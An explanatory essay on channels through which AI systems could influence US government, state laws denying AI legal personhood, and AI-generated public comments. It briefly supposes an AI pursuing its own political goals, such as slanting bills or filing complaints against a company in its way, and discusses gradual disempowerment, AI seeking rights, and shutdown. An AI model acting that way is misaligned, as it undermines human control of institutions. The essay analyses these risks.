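# How AI Systems Could Gain Political Influence: Institutional Channels, Personhood Bans and Human Proxies

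## How outsiders influence government, and what legal personhood has to do with it

AI systems can affect what a government decides without holding office, voting or having legal rights. They draft court filings, letters to legislators and comments on proposed regulations, and officials ask them for summaries and advice. Whether the law should recognise an AI system as a person is a separate question, though public debate often conflates the two. Some American states have passed statutes that rule out such recognition. How far these statutes limit AI influence depends on how anyone comes to influence a government.

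### The channels

A channel is a route by which someone outside a decision can affect what a government decides. Some channels are formal, meaning that law sets the procedure. Others are informal, like a phone call to a legislator's office. The main ones in the United States are these:

| Channel | What goes in | What the government must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on proposed rules | Written facts, views or arguments about a rule that an agency has proposed | Consider them, and answer those that raise a significant issue |
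| Lawsuits | A claim that someone has broken the law and caused an injury | Rule on the claim, if only to dismiss it |
| Lobbying | Letters, conversations and draft wording for legislators and officials | Nothing |
| Records requests | A description of the documents wanted | Decide by a deadline and give reasons for a refusal |
| Complaints and tips | A report that someone has broken a rule | Usually little; most agencies choose which reports to pursue |
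| Public meetings | Spoken or written testimony | Keep an open meeting open to everyone; no duty to act on what people say |
| Election money | Gifts to candidates, or spending on advertisements | Nothing, and trading an official act for money is a crime |
| Advice to officials | Briefings, analysis, drafts, answers to questions | Nothing; officials choose whom to ask |

Public comments place one of the stronger duties on government. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (National Archives text), a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a notice of its proposal, give "interested persons" a chance to submit written data, views or arguments, and issue the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs, grants, benefits and contracts, so a good deal of government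 work never goes through this process.

The courts added the agency's duty to respond to comments, which is not in the Act's text, as Levin (2025) recounts in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. For decades judges treated silence on an important objection as a sign that the agency had acted arbitrarily, and in 2015 the Supreme Court described responding to significant comments as a procedural duty under the Act itself. Levin defends the duty partly because it ensures that the agency considers what people send. The duty depends on the point a comment raises, so one letter with a good objection can trigger it, while a hundred thousand letters that only express approval may well not.

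The Freedom of Information Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, opens agency records to "any person" who reasonably describes them, subject to a list of exemptions. The agency has 20 working days to decide and can normally extend that by no more than ten. A requester who still gets nothing can sue. The agency must then answer the complaint within 30 days, and it bears the burden of justifying what it withheld. The judge reviews the matter afresh, and an employee who disobeys the court's order can be punished for contempt. In any federal suit, the plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the court can remedy, and capacity to sue, which means the legal ability to be a party.

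Lobbying and advice carry no such duties. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), twenty college instructors objected that their employer held its formal policy discussions only with representatives of a faculty association they had not joined. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. The Constitution protects the freedom to speak and to petition, the Court held, but it gives nobody a right to make officials listen or respond. Unless a statute provides otherwise, "the State must be free to consult or not to consult whomever it pleases." (Public meetings are a partial exception. A school board that opens its meetings to the public cannot then shut out one part of the public, as the Court had decided eight years earlier.)

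The instructors in *Knight* wanted officials to consult them, but they lost because the Constitution leaves officials free to choose whom they consult. The same freedom lets an official consult an AI system rather than a union or a constituent, without needing anyone's permission under the Constitution.

So the law's definitions of a "person" matter most in the channels where the government owes something in return. Election money is an exception, because federal law is strict about who may give even though the government owes donors nothing. The law bars foreign nationals from giving at all, and it bars corporations from giving directly to candidates for federal office.

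### Legal persons, human and otherwise

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, and all other legal persons, such as companies, are juristic persons. *Legal subject*, a glossary entry from COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, compares legal personhood to an avatar that lets a human being or an organisation play a role in law, without implying anything about whether the holder is a moral person. Usage varies. COHUBICOL uses "legal person" only for juristic persons, which American courts often call "artificial persons" or "artificial entities".

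A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue a supplier who fails to deliver. People do the signing and suing, but the rights and debts belong to the company and outlast its founders. Congress wrote the main statutes on outside influence with organisations in mind. In the National Archives text, the definition of "person" for both comments and records requests covers individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and other organisations, except federal agencies. A company can therefore comment on a rule just as its owner can.

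It does not vote, though, with a few exceptions. In 2008 the Delaware legislature changed the charter of Fenwick Island, a small beach town, so that a trust, partnership or company that owns property there could have one vote in town elections. By October 2025, according to WHYY's *'The stuff of science fiction'*, 214 such entities had registered. They made up 12% of the town's registered voters, which implies a roll of nearly 1,800 in a place with 400 full-time residents; owners who live elsewhere can vote there too. The ACLU of Delaware, a civil liberties group, found at least five towns in the state that let entities vote. It sued Fenwick Island in December 2025, arguing that these votes dilute the votes of human beings. (The group is itself a corporation, so one juristic person was asking a court to stop others from voting.)

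The trial judge dismissed the suit in May 2026. In *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*, Karsnitz (2026) ruled that the challengers had not overcome the presumption that the charter is constitutional, and that the wisdom of the policy was a matter for legislators. Karsnitz did not hold that companies have a right to vote, and acknowledged that visions of faceless corporations "or even HAL", the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town are frightening. The Delaware Supreme Court heard the appeal in September and paused it on 13 November to give the legislature time to consider a bill, HB 430, as the ACLU of Delaware records in *Voting is for the people. Not corporations*. Bouthier (2026) also reported the delay in *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting*.

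Personhood is more a bundle of rights than a single status, and legislatures can grant those rights one at a time. The Fenwick Island trusts were legal persons before 2008 but had no vote until a change to the charter gave them one. A human being still casts the ballot, because the entity must appoint an adult United States citizen to do so by notarised power of attorney. The charter provisions that appear in the judge's opinion do not cover how the trustee or manager chooses a candidate, whether alone or on the advice of software.

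### Four questions for every channel

The Fenwick Island ballot has an owner, a person who casts it and someone who makes the choice, and these need not be the same. Much the same is true of a comment, a lawsuit or a donation. For any channel it helps to ask:

1. Who may use it?
2. Who wrote the content?
3. Who decided to act?
4. What effect does the act have?

Legal personhood bears directly on who may use a channel, but an AI system can still shape what a person sends through one, as in this invented case. A federal agency proposes requiring shops to post their workers' schedules two weeks ahead. The owner of a hardware shop has an AI system that reads new regulatory notices for her. It picks out this one, drafts three pages arguing that the agency's cost estimate ignores shops with fewer than five employees, and shows her the draft. She reads the first page, agrees with it, then signs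 the comment and sends it to the agency.

Suppose that only legal persons may comment and that no AI system can be one. Her comment is still valid because she is a natural person, the proposal plainly affects her, and the comment carries her name. But an AI system wrote the whole comment, and the decision to comment was only partly hers, since she would never have heard of the proposal without the system. The agency must still answer the point about small shops if it is significant, just as if she had written the comment herself.

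The shop owner is a human proxy, meaning a person who acts in a channel in their own name while an AI system supplies the content, the decision to act, or both. The term doesn't imply dishonesty, and she believes at least the first page of what she signed.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, drew part of this distinction before tools like hers were common. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance came from software, and a falsely attributed comment as one that bears the name of somebody who did not submit it. The shop owner's comment is computer-generated and correctly attributed. If the software had filed the same three pages under her name without asking her, the attribution would be false and somebody might face prosecution.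 ACUS recommends that agencies consider a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is submitting the comment, which she would pass. ACUS also addresses authorship by suggesting that agencies flag computer-generated comments where they can identify them, but it warns that these may be hard to tell apart from human writing.

Rules about access are still useful. Requiring a human signature gives the agency someone to question and prosecutors someone to charge if the facts turn out to be invented. It also slows the process, because a person has to approve each submission. How much protection this provides depends on how carefully people read what they sign, which no definition of personhood can determine.

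### Three ways AI influence can arise

In the simplest case, a person uses an AI system as a tool. For example, a trade association that wants a lower tax on its members' products has an AI system write its lobbying letters. People still choose the aim and decide to pursue it, but using AI changes how much the work costs.

An AI system might instead use a channel to pursue an aim of its own, one that neither its developer nor its user gave it. For example, it might slant a draft bill or file complaints against a company that stood in its way.

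Many ordinary uses of AI can also add up to political influence that no person or AI system intended. If thousands of legislative aides ask the same few models to summarise the same bills, and those models tend to leave out the same kinds of objection, policy may shift.

All three appear in Nay's *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, an essay from the weeks after OpenAI released an early GPT-3.5 model. Nay expected AI to begin by assisting human lobbyists, and saw some good in that, since cheaper lobbying might help non-profits and individual citizens more than it helps well-funded organisations. Nay focused less on the obvious danger of power-seeking AI than on a slow drift towards policies that human lobbyists would not have pursued, as humans oversaw less and less of the drafting. This worried Nay partly because legislation is, in Nay's view, the best available record of what citizens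 value, and AI systems ought to learn from it. The record loses its worth for that purpose if AI systems have helped to write it.

Most of the evidence on AI in political channels concerns AI as a tool and the accumulation of ordinary uses. Much less of it concerns AI systems that pursue political goals of their own, and such cases would be hard to detect. A letter that an AI system wrote to please its user may look the same to a senator as one it wrote to advance its own goals.

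An AI system does not need to be a legal person for any of this to happen. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls some advanced AI systems a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises, because they already screen job applicants, decide loans and steer what people read. The paper presents this as a claim about function and expressly attributes no personhood to the systems. "Actor" may be the wrong word for software that mostly does what its customers ask, but it seems right that a system can have a great deal of influence without any legal standing.

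If ordinary uses of AI build up far enough, the result is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take their place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden seizure of power or a coordinated plan among AI systems, because institutions have served people largely out of a need for their work, taxes and cooperation.

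## What the laws against AI personhood say

Four American states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. All four laws are short, and none mentions lobbying, elections or public comments. Two ban AI personhood, while the other two only change the legal definition of "person".

| State | Rule | Whom it binds | Effect on companies |
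|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Names nobody in particular | Existing entities keep their status |
| North Dakota | "Person" in the state code does not include AI | Anyone who applies the code | "Organization" stays in the definition |
| Utah | No grant or recognition of legal personhood for AI | Courts, the Legislature, local councils, and other public bodies that decide cases or make rules | None; companies are not on the list of exclusions |
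| Tennessee | "Person" in the state code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines | Anyone who applies the code | None; companies can still be persons |

### Two bans and two definitions

Idaho's law against AI personhood also covers animals and nature, which campaigners elsewhere had been asking courts to recognise as legal persons. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) traces the law to Tammy Nichols, a state representative who warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman teaches animal law and opposes these statutes.

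Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) reproduces the Idaho section, which is in the chapter on parties to civil lawsuits. The section defines neither AI nor personhood, and it bars only the *granting* of personhood. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) describes the usual legal view that a state creates companies but only recognises human beings, who are persons before any official issues a birth certificate. Someone suing in an AI system's name could argue that Idaho need not grant anything, because the system is already a person. An Idaho judge would probably reject that argument, but the text doesn't quite rule it out.

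*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations, under Utah law, of either an individual or "a person other than an individual", so an AI system can't qualify as something like a human being or as something like a company. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it" (quoted in Liebman). But the bill's definition allows for persons who are not human, and Utah's companies keep their status because they are not among the eleven excluded categories, which include AI, plants and weather. The bill defines "body of water" and "land" but not artificial intelligence.

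The Utah ban names the Legislature, but a legislature generally cannot bind later ones, so a future majority could repeal the section or override it with a new statute. The ban has more force against judges, city councils and agencies. It doesn't apply to private parties or restrict which letters a legislator reads. It also may not survive in its present form, because the Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, has challenged it as a violation of the separation of powers. The case was pending in June 2026.

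A draft before the North Dakota Legislative Assembly declared that an individual's rights are superior to those of AI, animals, corporations and governmental entities, and denied all of these personhood "or any right personhood entails". A separate clause would have exempted existing companies. Legislators replaced all of this with the much narrower one-paragraph definition they enacted. Under the Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, "person" in the state code means an individual, an organisation or a government body, and does not include AI.

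Tennessee legislators narrowed their bill in the same way. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which include attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office. The sponsors proposed to define "life" and to define a natural person as a living member of the human species. LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate removed both definitions in April 2026 and kept only the exclusion of AI from the word "person". FastDemocracy's bill tracker entry, *HB 849*, lists votes of 26 to 6 in one chamber and 93 to 2 in the other.

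A definition is weaker than a ban in one respect, because it settles only what "person" means where the code uses that word. Legislators in North Dakota or Tennessee could still give AI systems a right by naming them in a new statute, without changing the definition. North Dakota's phrase about "any right personhood entails" would at least have hindered an agency or a court that wanted to grant rights one by one, but none of the four enacted laws has a similar provision. Even Utah's ban is unclear on this point, since its definition of legal personhood covers "the legal rights and obligations" of a person, which could mean all of them together or any of them individually.

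### The broader bills

At least nine state legislatures have considered or passed laws against AI personhood, according to Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026). Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list of eleven categories. The Washington sponsor was reacting to a vote in the city of Everett that gave legal rights to a river, and the bill covers AI because Utah's list included it.

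Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state to ban AI personhood. In March 2026, its House voted 94 to 2 for a bill that would have barred personhood for AI, animals and natural features while preserving it for every entity that already had it. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 21 April, and BillTrack50's *HB3546* lists no later action before marking it dead on 14 May.

Ohio's House Bill 469 is far more ambitious. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* opens by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and denying them any form of legal personhood. It then goes on to particular activities:

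- An AI system could not be a spouse or domestic partner, whether of a human being or of another AI system.
- It could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such appointment would be void.
- The law would not recognise it as able to own or control property, including money and patents. Whatever it earned or made would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
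- It could not be liable for anything. Responsibility for harm would fall on the owner or user who "directed or employed the AI", and on the developer if a defect caused the harm.

The bar on marriage matters because a spouse can inherit, and often makes medical decisions for a partner who is unable to.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page dates the bill's first committee hearing to October 2025. The Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* showed the bill still in that committee in late August 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

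### Status, role and responsibility

These laws and bills contain three kinds of clauses. A status clause denies AI systems legal personhood. A role clause bars them from a particular position, such as company director or property owner. A responsibility clause makes a human or a company responsible for what an AI system does. The four enacted laws consist almost entirely of status clauses, while Ohio's bill contains all three kinds.

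A status clause has an effect only where another law depends on whether something is a "person". Tennessee's new definition does not affect a comment like the hardware shop owner's, because a human signed it. It does not affect a lobbying letter either, because no law requires the writer of a letter to be a person. The definition would matter if somebody tried to file a lawsuit with an AI system as the party or register a company with one as the owner, but courts and registrars would very likely have refused that before 2026 too.

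A law that excludes AI systems from the definition of "person" also excludes them from the duties that a code imposes on persons. For example, a state law might make it a crime for a person to knowingly send an agency a false complaint. If an AI agent sends one without its owner's knowledge, it is hard to see who has committed the crime, because the agent isn't a person and the owner didn't act knowingly. This gap existed before any statute mentioned AI, and a status clause doesn't close it.

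Each of these clauses is also limited to its own state. Idaho's applies "in the state of Idaho", Tennessee's to the Tennessee Code, and Ohio's to the laws of Ohio. Congress defined who counts as a "person" entitled to comment on a federal rule or request federal records, and no state can amend those definitions. The state statutes can still matter in federal court, because federal law sometimes borrows from state law, as it does for parts of the test for capacity to sue.

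Role clauses are more relevant to political influence because they restrict who may run companies, which can lobby, sue and pay for political advertising. Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI system as a director, but it would not stop a human director from approving whatever an AI system proposed. The words "or similar role" might cover an AI agent that manages a business without a formal title, though a court would have to decide that. American courts also normally apply the law of the state that chartered a company to decide who may run it, so a firm from a more permissive state might well operate in Ohio with an AI manager. The property clause is similarly limited, because an AI system with no money of its own can still spend its owner's money on a campaign if the owner lets it.

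The responsibility clauses are the most original part of the bill and among the most confusing. An "owner" includes anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" an AI system, which seems to make every developer an owner and blurs the bill's later distinction between developers and owners. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone. But parent companies and key stakeholders would remain protected from a subsidiary's debts unless the injured party could show one of a few things, such as that the subsidiary was deliberately underfunded or that a parent hiding behind layers of companies directly controlled the AI. Because any attempt to hold an AI system liable would be void, someone harmed by software whose owner had vanished could not recover anything from money the software controlled.

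Little of this would apply to political influence anyway. The bill's safety duties concern direct harm to individuals or property, and its reporting duty concerns serious injury, death and major property damage. Its general liability clause covers "indirect harm", but a court seems unlikely to award damages over an AI system's slanted summary that led a committee to vote for a bad law.

### The case for a bright line

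In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any right given to AI systems would lead to further rights until humans had lost power over their own institutions. They accept that today's systems may be conscious in some way, but argue that these systems lack the unified and lasting subject of experience on which human personhood rests. They also reject the more modest idea of treating AI systems as juristic persons, like companies, because they think this too would lead to further rights.

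Hoel (2026) lays out the steps in a shorter essay, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*. Rights exist to free their holder from control, so every right given to an AI system reduces control over it. People find it easier to see a person in a chatbot than in a company, and the chatbot can argue for its own rights. Once AI systems have any rights, some will use them to get more. Because software can be copied, AI voters would soon outnumber human ones. Hoel adds that an AI system could take a shortcut by running a company, which would in effect give it all the rights companies have collected over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections.

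The point about copying is convincing for votes and anything else that governments count per person, but less convincing for other rights. An agency that receives a thousand copies of the same comment has no more to answer than if it had received one, and copying an AI system that owned a house would not give it a second house.

The history of companies gives some support to the claim that gaining some rights leads to gaining more. Companies first gained the rights to own property and make contracts, and in a few Delaware towns entities now vote in local elections, as the trusts and companies on Fenwick Island's rolls do. But that took a very long time, and it has not led to companies voting for governors or presidents. Hoel expects AI systems to gain rights faster because they can argue and companies can't, which is plausible. However, an AI system doesn't need rights to argue. It can already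 make the case for AI rights to any user who asks, and legislators are free to listen. A ban on personhood does not remove that pressure, though it has some value because legislators who give in must first repeal a statute in public.

For now, public opinion is against AI personhood. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The institute campaigns against AI personhood, and Aguirre is its president. Someone who believes in the slippery slope would reply that now is the time to pass a ban, while it is easy.

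The company shortcut seems the strongest part of the argument, and the one existing laws do least about. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, but none of those states changed its rules for companies. If Delaware adopted a proposal for companies run entirely by AI agents, an agent could run a company without being recognized as a person. Only something like Ohio's bar on AI holding company office addresses that, so the argument supports limits on the roles AI can hold better than it supports the personhood bans that states have passed.

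The sponsors of these bills talk more about accountability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that it "prevents artificial intelligence from being used to claim legal standing or avoid accountability". Some scholars on the left share the worry. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that machines are not the kind of thing that can have or be denied rights, and that robot rights could protect the makers of AI from the law. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, as quoted in *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, has one rule against AI personhood and another against AI serving as a "liability shield".

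It is reasonable to fear that a developer could set up an AI system as a separate legal person with no assets, let it take the blame, and leave the victims with nobody worth suing. But developers can already do much of this with an underfunded subsidiary, which is presumably why the Ohio bill deals with subsidiaries. Legal personhood also does not automatically excuse the people behind the entity. A company is a legal person, but an employee who commits fraud on its behalf can still go to prison. Accountability depends on the rules about who pays, which the four enacted laws leave out.

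### The case against exclusion

Rost objects that legislators are deciding too early. None of the laws or bills has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless the legislature renewed it, and none provides for a scientific review. Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would have "inner experience" of some kind in the next ten years was between 25 and 30 percent. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", the doctrine that human beings are made in God's image. Rost proposes a ten-year sunset clause, or a requirement that legislators reconsider the law if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

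This is a good argument against declaring AI nonsentient. It is much weaker against the four laws now in force, because none of them mentions consciousness or sentience. Legal personhood does not depend on consciousness. Companies feel nothing but are legal persons, and dogs are not, though they presumably feel a good deal. A legislature can therefore refuse to make AI systems legal persons without taking a view on their inner lives, as Tennessee did after its Senate deleted the definition of "life".

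Rost also exaggerates in writing that such laws settle the question permanently, since any of these legislatures can reopen it by passing another statute. Still, old definitions tend to stay in the code because nobody has a reason to look at them, so a fixed review date would do some good with almost no effort.

The scientific trigger is harder to defend. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test can establish by itself whether a system is conscious, since somebody must still interpret the result, and that disputes over AI consciousness stand in for a larger dispute over legal protection. If they are right, a panel of scientists could report new findings about how AI systems work and leave legislators no closer to an answer. It would also follow that Ohio can't establish by statute that AI is nonsentient. The state can decide as a matter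 of policy how its officials will treat AI systems, and the bill would be better if it did only that.

A different objection is that some rights for AI systems would make human beings safer. Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) propose giving AI systems a few of the rights that make commerce possible, such as the right to bring claims for injuries. Humans and AI systems could then make many small deals that benefit both, and each side would have more to lose from a fight. The proposal assumes that AI systems have goals of their own that a bargain can satisfy. If such systems exist or soon will, the argument is sensible, and Ohio's clauses on property and liability would make the bargain much harder. The drawback is that an AI system with enforceable claims and its own money could also spend that money on politics, which Hoel fears. Anyone who favours economic rights for AI therefore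 needs a separate rule on election money, because personhood bans don't include one.

Alexander and Simon respond to the fear that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights (the numbers that training produced) and current state, from a kill-switch, which deletes it. They argue that giving AI systems the kind of personhood companies have wouldn't prevent a shutdown, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. If some future systems counted as natural persons, the law could still allow their suspension, as it allows quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial. They add that a system with rights may be more willing to cooperate with a shutdown than one that expects deletion. They don't support rights for today's systems or building systems that would deserve them,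 and they describe their proposal as a plan B in case a ban on such systems fails.

They do show that an AI system could in principle have rights and still be subject to an off-switch. But the comparison with companies is less reassuring than it looks, because dissolving a company doesn't shut down the software that ran it, and that software could be managing another company the next day. An off-switch also doesn't limit what a system does while it is on. An AI system with rights could sue, lobby and donate for years without giving anyone grounds to suspend it.

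A person in quarantine or pre-trial detention can normally ask a judge for release. An AI system with the same protection could go to court, which no software can do now. The judge would need evidence of what the system might do if it kept running. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI could carry out the safety review, such as the Scientist AI proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In that case, the judge would rely on one AI system's advice when deciding the rights of another.

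## Comments on proposed rules

State laws against AI personhood don't cover comments on proposed federal rules. Even an unknown commenter with a good argument can influence an agency, because a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored the argument.

### From proposal to courtroom

The agency begins by publishing a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, that gives the text or substance of the proposal and cites the law that authorises it. Courts usually also expect the agency to reveal the data it relied on, since nobody can criticise a cost estimate without seeing how the agency reached it. The public then typically has a month or two to comment, mostly through the website Regulations.gov.

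The Administrative Procedure Act lets "interested persons" comment on proposed rules but doesn't define the term, and in practice agencies don't check whether commenters have an interest. Commenters don't have to live in the United States or show that the rule would affect them, and they can comment anonymously on Regulations.gov.

The agency must then consider the comments, but it only has to answer points that, if correct, would cast doubt on its reasoning or give it cause to change the rule. It can adopt a suggestion, reject it with reasons, or drop the proposal. If the comments lead it to a rule that nobody could have foreseen from the notice, it normally has to publish a new notice and take comments again.

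Anyone injured by the final rule can sue. The judge considers only the record the agency had, including the comments, and decides whether the agency's reasoning holds up. A later lawsuit can therefore rely on a comment that didn't persuade the agency, as LDAD's *Public Commenting Tips* (2026) tells citizens.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a plan to cut smog-forming pollution in 23 states, and commenters questioned whether it would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. In 2024, the Supreme Court put the plan on hold by five votes to four in *Ohio v. EPA*, largely because the agency had not properly answered that concern.

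### Why one comment can outweigh a million

Suppose the hardware shop owner attaches payroll records from forty small shops to her comment on the scheduling rule, and the records show that the rule would cost them three times the agency's estimate. The agency has to correct the estimate, exempt small shops, or explain why the records don't change its decision. If it does none of these, a trade association can ask a judge to throw the rule out. If a million people instead send only the sentence "I oppose this rule", the agency can answer all of them in a line or two, because they have given it an opinion but no information.

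Marcum and Paine (2026), who draw on their experience handling comments in federal jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has advised that nobody at an agency needs to read every copy of an identical comment, according to Texifter, which sells software for sorting comments. Stuart Shapiro, a former official in the White House budget office, said comment periods are "not a plebiscite" in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026).

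*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and earlier work that found mass campaigns had little measurable influence. But it also cites Love's study of 854 rules, in which about two-thirds of the comments that agencies cited came with no change to the binding text. Love suspects that agencies answer comments partly to protect themselves in court.

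Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, start with the rule text that changed. They collected 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies over ten years and used language models to match them to individual provisions. Among comments matched to a provision that the agency then rewrote, 11% contained wording that went straight into the final rule. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26%. Human reviewers upheld 80% of these labels in a sample. Shared wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, since the agency may have heard the same phrase in a meeting, but it suggests that a well-drafted comment has a fair chance of influencing the final rule.

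Proposed rules can change substantially before they become final. Leahey's main finding is the title of the paper, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Spangher and colleagues used Leahey's prompts to identify provisions, but found that 57% survived in their own data.

An AI system that can find the mistake in a cost estimate has a larger effect than one that mass-produces opinions. Finding such a mistake used to take a lawyer, an economist and several weeks, so the system could help people who have never been able to afford either professional. By Spangher and colleagues' count, specialists wrote 30% of all comments, but fewer than one in ten of the comments from individuals. The system could equally help a company that already has a lawyer and an economist to send ten such comments where it used to send one.

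### Fake comments before chatbots

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign supporting the repeal that produced 8.5 million of these. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of them made up the consent and attached real people's names to the comments. A 19-year-old college student used software to file another 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

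None of this required a language model. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, investigators caught on because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so similar. The commission repealed the rules in December, as it had proposed in May, so it is unclear what either side's efforts achieved.

Two years later Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, got rid of the repetition. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on old comments and used it to send 1,001 new ones to a federal website about Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments received. When Weiss asked people to tell machine-written comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss then identified the comments to the agency and withdrew them. (A Medicaid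 waiver has its own comment period and isn't a rule under the Act, but the web form works in much the same way.)

### The campaign in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Items on the board's agenda usually draw no more than five comments. The agency's cybersecurity team contacted some of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

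This evidence is worrying but weak. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 were fake, and the agency drew no firm conclusion. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick advertises a tool that helps people write individual letters instead of form letters, but its chief executive credited the numbers to outreach to more than half a million people in its database, which sounds like an ordinary campaign. The board had other reasons to vote no. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

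Still, the number of messages probably counted for more here than it would at a federal agency. Insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. A writer who watched the meeting recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many board members cited concerned citizens as they explained themselves. The federal Act doesn't govern this board, and some of its members are local politicians, who have good reason to count letters because they have to face voters.

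CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign That Used Residents' Identities* (2026) describes similar emails sent to air board members in the San Francisco Bay Area through another AI-powered platform, Speak4. Those emails went to the members privately and not into a public file. State legislators have asked California's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written.

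### How many comments AI writes

Few people have measured how much of the text in comments on proposed rules is AI-written. *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, an article from the Technology Policy Institute, covers all 144 comments filed in two FCC proceedings on telephone networks and satellites. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the article, according to a note at the top. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, rated 131 of the comments entirely human and two entirely AI-generated. One filing that fell in between came from the satellite company Embratel. Its sections on the company's own situation looked human, while the more routine later sections mostly scored above 50% on Pangram's scale.

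These comments came mostly from companies and trade groups, so they provide little evidence about mass campaigns, and a detector can miss AI-written text that somebody has edited. In the nearest comparison, which covers legislatures, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that AI wrote about 2% of recent British texts and 6.5% of recent Swedish ones. Its method wrongly flagged almost no texts from before modern chatbots.

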